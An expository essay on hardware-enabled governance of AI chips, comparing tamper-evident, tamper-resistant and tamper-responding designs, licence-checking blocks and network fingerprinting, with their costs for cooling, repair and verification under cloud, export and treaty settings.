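An attacker who owns a chip can work on it for months, so a regulator shouldn't expect governance hardware to withstand every attack. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* uses the word "tamper-proof" only for protection that no relevant attacker can defeat. Nobody has demonstrated such protection against a state that has the chip in its own laboratory. Designers can still aim for weaker protection. Tamper-resistant hardware makes a break-in expensive, tamper-responding hardware erases its secrets or disables itself when it detects a break-in, and tamper-evident hardware leaves traces that an inspector can find.

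### Evidence or resistance

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari argues that a state opening its own AI chips should leave signs that someone can later detect. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors keep accounts of declared material, seal it and watch it by camera. They can't physically stop a government from taking it, but they make it likely that other governments will find out. For companies and smugglers, Ansari thinks it is enough that cheating costs more than complying.

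Tamper evidence is also quicker to provide than built-in protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI servers would take 2 to 10 person-years and could be ready within one to three years. Accelerators with protection built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery and no means of disabling the chip, and a false alarm leads to an investigation instead of a disabled accelerator. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do this unnoticed to a large share of a data centre's chips.

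Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that tamper evidence is useful only where inspectors can examine the GPUs and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. A smuggled accelerator meets neither condition, because no inspector will see it and it keeps working. Ansari also recognises limits to the nuclear comparison. Border guards can detect nuclear material by its radiation, but a chip gives off no such signal, and the IAEA works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

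A state can let inspectors in and still withhold some chips. Petrie and Aarne expect cheating companies to tamper with only as many devices as they could plausibly report as lost. If a verifier accepts losses of 0.1% a year from a data centre with 100,000 chips, the owner can report 100 chips lost each year and send them to a laboratory, and inspectors will never see the broken seals. A hundred chips are plenty for forging a safety report but far too few for hiding a tenth of the data centre's work. An inspection scheme therefore needs a strict limit on unexplained losses and must treat a missing chip much like an opened one.

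Petrie and Aarne also distinguish claims about the past from promises about the future. A verifier who finds a broken seal knows that last month's reports may be false, which is enough for checking compliance, but the seal doesn't stop next month's training run. If the chip itself is supposed to enforce a promise, it has to respond to tampering before the attacker can disable that enforcement.

### How existing schemes grade protection

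The US government certifies products that handle cryptographic keys under the FIPS 140-3 standard. The physical requirements of its four levels range roughly from none at the lowest to an immediate response to tampering at the highest.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts, with no special protection |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | A strong enclosure that erases keys when someone opens a cover or door |
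| 4 | A complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases keys at once, with protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified at level 4, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. None was an AI accelerator. They found no public break of any of the four, and little public information about how the defences work. Researchers at Cambridge extracted keys from an older IBM security processor without attacking its enclosure, by exploiting the commands that its software accepted.

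The current Levels 3 and 4 also don't fit accelerators. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests similar standards for AI hardware that also cover side channels and the demands of high-performance chips.

A FIPS level mainly describes which protections a product has. The smartcard scheme under Common Criteria, an international certification system, is meant to measure how hard a card is to break. A laboratory attacks the card and gives each successful attack points for the time it took, the attackers' expertise, their knowledge of the design, the number of samples they needed and the equipment they used. A card earns the highest rating if every attack the laboratory finds scores at least 31 points.

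The laboratory scores each attack separately for developing it and for repeating it on another card. These scores correspond to the fixed cost and the cost per chip in the previous section. The total alone could mislead a regulator, because an attack that is hard to develop but easy to repeat can score the same as one that is easy to develop but hard to repeat. A regulator worried about 8,000 smuggled chips should care mostly about how hard the attack is to repeat, while one worried about a single forged safety report has to consider both scores.

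An attack also scores higher for difficulty if it needs confidential knowledge of the design. Hardware used under a treaty would lose that advantage, because rival states would want to inspect the design before trusting it. Its protection would have to come from the time, skill and equipment that an attack needs even when the attacker has the plans.

Accelerator makers promise little protection against physical attack. NVIDIA's threat model excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", and Intel and AMD exclude even TEE.fail, a much cheaper attack. A vendor may hold a certificate for its cryptographic circuits, but a level 1 certificate would not show that they resist physical attack. There appears to be no published smartcard-style evaluation of an AI accelerator, so a regulator has no score to compare with the cost of cheating.

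### Shields and leakage protection inside the chip

The most direct defence against microprobing is to run other wires over and under the ones that carry secrets. In *iPROBE V2*, Gao, Wang and colleagues designed such a shield for a circuit that encrypts data with AES, the most widely used cipher. Each shield wire carries a signal, and a protected copy of that signal runs deeper in the chip. If an attacker cuts through the shield, the two signals no longer match, and a comparator raises an alarm that can reset the chip or erase its keys.

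The shield covered both faces of the circuit and reduced the area open to probing by nearly 80%. It added 1.9% to the circuit's area, 7.2% to its power use and 24% to its wiring length, and slowed it by 0.6%. Gao and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the complete layout, which is the right assumption for an open design, but they tested a 32 nm layout on a computer and did not build the chip. The wiring was also too crowded for the upper shield to go on the best layer, so the two-sided version protected the front less well than a front-only shield.

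On an accelerator, this overhead would be negligible because it would apply only to the small circuit that handles keys. The bigger limitation is that the alarm responds only to cutting. Researchers have used lasers to read SRAM and registers through the back of the chip without cutting a wire, and the shield would not detect that. The designer would need separate sensors for light and heat.

Leakage through power use and emissions needs different protection. One option is masking, which hides secret values behind random numbers but can multiply the size of a circuit. If masking and other protections enlarged a signing circuit of 40,000 transistors fivefold, it would have 200,000 transistors, one 400,000th of the number in an H100. A chip with a single signing circuit has plenty of room for this, so the obstacles are design effort and testing. A PUF adds to both, because the designer also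 has to protect the error correction and the circuit that reads the PUF.

Limiting how often the chip signs takes almost no chip area. One signature a minute is ample for location checks. At that rate, an attacker who needed a million recordings of the chip signing would have to wait almost two years. The limit has to survive a restart, so the chip needs a counter in permanent memory that the owner can't reset.

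### Enclosures that respond, and PUFs as sensors

An enclosure that responds to tampering has sensors in its walls, usually a mesh of fine conducting tracks. A drill or probe changes the mesh's resistance or capacitance, and the device erases its keys. Another method fills the enclosure with radio waves and detects changes in how they reflect. Petrie and Aarne note that researchers had tested the prototype only against metal probes. Sensors for light, radiation, temperature and voltage can detect other kinds of attack.

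The sensors need power at all times, including during shipping and storage. Petrie and colleagues propose powering them with a battery and triggering the tamper response if the battery loses power. A flat battery would then wipe the chip's keys, and the owner would have to return the chip for new ones.

Erasing the key is enough to protect attestation, because the chip can no longer sign anything, but an operating licence needs more because the accelerator can still compute. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider permanently disabling the chip, for example by setting thousands of antifuses spread through it or by discharging a capacitor into critical components. The antifuses would have to be part of the chip's design, while capacitors could be added to the circuit board of an existing product. With either method, a false alarm would destroy a working chip. If one chip in 1,000 had a false alarm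 each year, an owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each.

A rival who could trigger the tamper response remotely could use it to destroy a data centre's chips, so *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes keeping the detection and response circuits entirely separate from the processor that communicates with the outside world.

A PUF can provide part of this protection without a battery. In a PUF enclosure, the chip measures the mesh in the walls and derives a key from the mesh's manufacturing variations. If an attacker drills through the wall while the power is off, the measurements change and the chip can't regenerate the key when it next starts. Once the chip has the key, the measuring circuit can monitor the mesh for tampering and erase the key if it detects any. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*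 notes that SRAM PUFs lack this tamper sensitivity.

Petrie and Aarne point out that regenerating the key might take seconds, while an active sensor responds in milliseconds, so a PUF enclosure still needs active sensing when the power is on. They add that, as with any PUF, the key is exposed while the chip uses it, unless the enclosure blocks all access to the circuits that hold it.

Destroying the key doesn't disable a chip unless the chip needs something that the key unlocks, such as encrypted firmware. But all chips of the same model can run the same firmware, so an attacker with one unencrypted copy, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use every accelerator whose enclosure they had broken.

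Heat from an accelerator would also make the response of a mesh around it drift, much as SRAM PUFs become noisier away from their enrolment temperature. Error correction that allowed for this drift might also allow for a very small hole. Petrie and colleagues warn that a GPU's high temperatures may upset the calibration of tamper sensors in general. No published test seems to have examined whether a PUF enclosure on an accelerator can distinguish the effects of heat from those of a hole.

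### Cooling, repairs and cost

FlexHEG, the proposal to pair each accelerator with a separate guarantee processor, depends on a sealed enclosure around both. The main physical obstacle is heat. When heat flows straight through a wall, the temperature difference between its two sides is

ΔT = (P ÷ A) × (L ÷ k),

where P is the heat, A is the area, L is the wall's thickness and k is how well the material conducts heat. Petrie and colleagues calculated this for a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres under 2 centimetres of copper. The difference is about 42 °C, so the chip would be at 62 °C if the outside of the copper stayed at 20 °C. That is acceptable.

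But solid copper can't detect tampering. Manufacturers often print a tamper mesh on plastic film, which conducts heat more than 1,000 times worse than copper. By the same formula, a film a tenth of a millimetre thick would add about 340 °C, which no chip would survive, so this kind of mesh can't go between the chip and its cooler.

The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and carry the heat out through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the coolant pipes through a protected opening, or keeping a closed loop of liquid inside and passing its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, they suggest metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. These are only proposals, and each opening gives an attacker a place to try to break in.

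Repairs are the other large problem with sealed enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions, or about six a day. Many of these may have needed only a restart, but technicians can't replace a part inside a sealed enclosure without breaking the seal.

This problem grows with the size of the enclosure. If 2% of accelerators fail each year (an illustrative figure), the chance that an enclosure needs repair in a given year is 2% if it holds one accelerator, 15% if it holds a server with eight, and 77% if it holds a rack with 72. The rack would lose about seven accelerators in five years. Its operator could install spares and leave the dead chips in place, which Petrie and Aarne think would suit NVIDIA's racks better than Google's, where each chip also passes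 data to its neighbours. Larger enclosures are easier to add to existing equipment, but an attacker who breaks into one gets access to every chip inside.

Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would accept an extra 1% to 2% on the cost of a data centre in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with support from senior leaders. Applied to a single $30,000 accelerator, those percentages come to $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. Nobody has published what a sealed accelerator would cost.

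### Thousands of small checks

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes a design that does not use an enclosure. Small blocks on the chip check licences, and each controls a piece of logic such as an adder or a switch that routes data. Each block keeps a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence, and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the block stops its piece of logic, and the chip's results become useless.

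The blocks hold only public keys, so there is no secret to extract. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the neighbouring logic. Petrie adds that circuits on processes below 7 nm are too fine for the most common ion-beam tools. That argument may not last, since Gao and colleagues cite newer ion beams with a precision below 10 nm.

Ansari objects that blocks this small leave little room for masking and glitch detectors. Masking hides secrets, so the main design doesn't need it, because it has none to hide. Glitch detectors are still relevant, because an attacker can try to disturb the power supply at the moment a block checks its licence, and such a disturbance can reach many blocks at once. Petrie proposes having the blocks check at random times and including glitch detectors. If this extra protection made every block five times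 as large, 10,000 blocks would take up about 2.5% of an H100 instead of 0.5%. That is a significant amount of area on a chip where every square millimetre is valuable, but it doesn't make the design impossible.

Ansari's point is stronger against the variants that do hold secrets. Petrie recommends including some of these in case someone breaks the public-key cryptography, for example with a quantum computer. One variant uses a shared AES key, and Petrie estimates its size from a leakage-resistant AES circuit said to occupy 20 square micrometres on a 40 nm process. That figure must be wrong, because an area that small holds about 30 logic gates and the smallest AES circuits need more than 2,000. The claim that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit in 1% of the chip therefore needs recalculating.

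Another variant uses no cryptography, and a PUF could supply its secret. The block holds 10,000 random bits, and the regulator keeps a copy. For each licence, the block picks 50 positions at random and the regulator sends back the bits at those positions. After 100 monthly licences, the owner could have seen up to 5,000 bits. Petrie estimates that the owner would then need about 2²⁵ guesses to fake a licence, or roughly a year at one guess per second. This assumes that half of the requested bits are always unknown, but some requests will contain fewer unknown bits, so a designer should allow a wider margin. Unlike the main design, this variant fails if someone reads the PUF.

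The design would also make data centres harder to run. The allowance resets to zero when the power goes off, so every chip needs new licences after a power cut, even if its old ones had not run out. A regulator's licensing service would therefore have to be reachable at any hour. Each block also sends out a 16-byte random number for each licence, or 160 kilobytes in total for a chip with 10,000 blocks. Petrie recognises that owners of data centres with no outside connection may worry that this data could carry other information.

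| Defence | Cooling | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield around the signing circuit | No real effect | No effect | About 2% more area and 7% more power for that circuit, plus a new chip design |
| Leakage protection | No real effect | No effect | A signing circuit several times larger, still a tiny part of the chip |
| Seals and cameras | No effect | Someone has to witness or record each repair | Mostly staff time |
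| Responding enclosure | Heat has to cross a sealed wall | Opening it erases the keys | Unknown, and false alarms can destroy chips |
| PUF enclosure | As above, and heat shifts the PUF's readings | The device needs a new key and certificate | Unknown, but no battery to protect it when switched off |
| Thousands of licence-checking blocks | No real effect | New licences after every loss of power | About 0.5% of the chip, perhaps more with glitch protection |

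### How much to expect from on-chip protection

Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured flexHEG or the off-switch, or tested either against physical attack. A 2024 RAND report, which Ansari quotes, calls for more research into keeping such mechanisms secure when an adversary has the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also calls for this research, and says that most published protections are for smartcards and microcontrollers, which use little power. Researchers still have to test these protections at the temperatures, clock speeds and feature sizes of AI chips. They may need chip makers' cooperation, though they could start with FPGAs.

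Lennart Heim, a co-author of the RAND report, has called for tempering enthusiasm about on-chip mechanisms. Another paper he co-wrote, which Ansari cites, rated detailed verification of workloads inside trusted execution environments as not yet possible without seeing the customer's code or data. Baker and colleagues, including Heim, think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any verification method, but only after substantial further research.

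Petrie and Aarne reply that the hardware only has to make cheating not worthwhile for most actors. They compare it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say made secret violations less worthwhile through impromptu inspections. This is a poor example because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it. The nuclear arms treaties that let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's sites from the late 1980s support the argument better, and they relied on inspectors more than on tamper-resistant devices.

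CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) offers a more persuasive reply by separating what can start now from what needs research. It recommends immediate country-level location checks and government funding for the higher-stakes mechanisms. AI companies would benefit from the same research, because they also need hardware that protects their models from theft. CNAS also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which publishes FIPS, to develop security standards for AI hardware. That would give regulators a standard to test against, which they lack. Ansari similarly argues that legislators should fund the immature mechanisms and avoid laws that assume they already work.

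### Checking from outside the chip

A verifier can also rely less on the chip, for instance by using the traffic recorders and power sensors that Baker and colleagues propose. The verifier would compare the devices' records with what the owner declared. Engineers could add some of these devices to existing accelerators.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) work out one version in detail in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. Their device sits where a data centre's network meets the outside world, hashes everything that passes, and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier later picks some of the hashes, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks, without showing the data to the verifier, that the declared work produced it. An owner who had run a secret workload would have trouble getting the results out of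 the building, because there would be no legitimate explanation for the extra data.

The device needs no processor that both sides trust. A passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything sent to the verifier, so the owner can confirm that it contains only hashes. Both sides also contribute to the device's random numbers, so neither can hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

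This moves the need for tamper resistance from the chip to the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone monitors the site so that no other cable or transmitter can carry data out, and they don't try to solve that problem. They acknowledge that their device detects results leaving the building, not secret computation. A state that used the results inside the building would escape detection. But guarding a few hundred metres of wall is a more familiar problem than guarding a circuit on each of 100,000 chips, and inspectors can check the wall without specialised laboratories.

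### What each setting needs

In a cooperative cloud, the company that owns the chips risks its reputation and its licence to operate if it cheats, so the verifier mainly needs to stop cheap attacks that a few employees could carry out quietly. Existing signed firmware and attestation protect against many of these, but TEE.fail showed that they don't stop someone who can attach a device to a server's memory. Seals on the servers, camera records and occasional visits would address that weakness, and the company could probably afford them. A PUF would change little here, since none of these weaknesses depends on how the chip stores its key.

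Export enforcement is harder because the smuggler has the chip and no inspector will visit. Tamper evidence is useless without inspections, so the hardware has to resist tampering or respond to it. If a smuggler earns a premium of $15,000 on each chip, extracting a key has to cost more than that for every chip, even after the first success. Shields, leakage protection and a key that differs from chip to chip all raise the cost of repeating an attack. Licences that the chip checks with a public key would help the most, since a smuggled chip would stop working even if the smuggler could forge its location.

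Under a treaty between rival states, both can afford the best laboratories, and one of them may have helped to design the hardware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state could steer the design of an enclosure towards a weakness only it knows about, such as sensitivity to a particular kind of laser. The parties would want a published design and the right to pick random chips, cut them open and compare them with it. A PUF enclosure could be useful because it needs no battery to protect an unpowered chip in a warehouse or on a ship. But the parties couldn't rely on it alone, or on any other single device, because one of them might have learned to defeat it.

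If the treaty only requires each side to prove what it has done, tamper evidence is a reasonable standard, provided that inspectors can choose which chips to see and can check the building's network connections. If the treaty also relies on chips to refuse forbidden work after a state has walked out, the hardware has to resist tampering without inspectors, by a government that no longer cares about being caught. Petrie and Aarne think that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, at a cost per device that nobody outside those governments can estimate. No published design can yet withstand such an attack, so a treaty signed in the next few years would have to plan for what happens after the inspectors leave.
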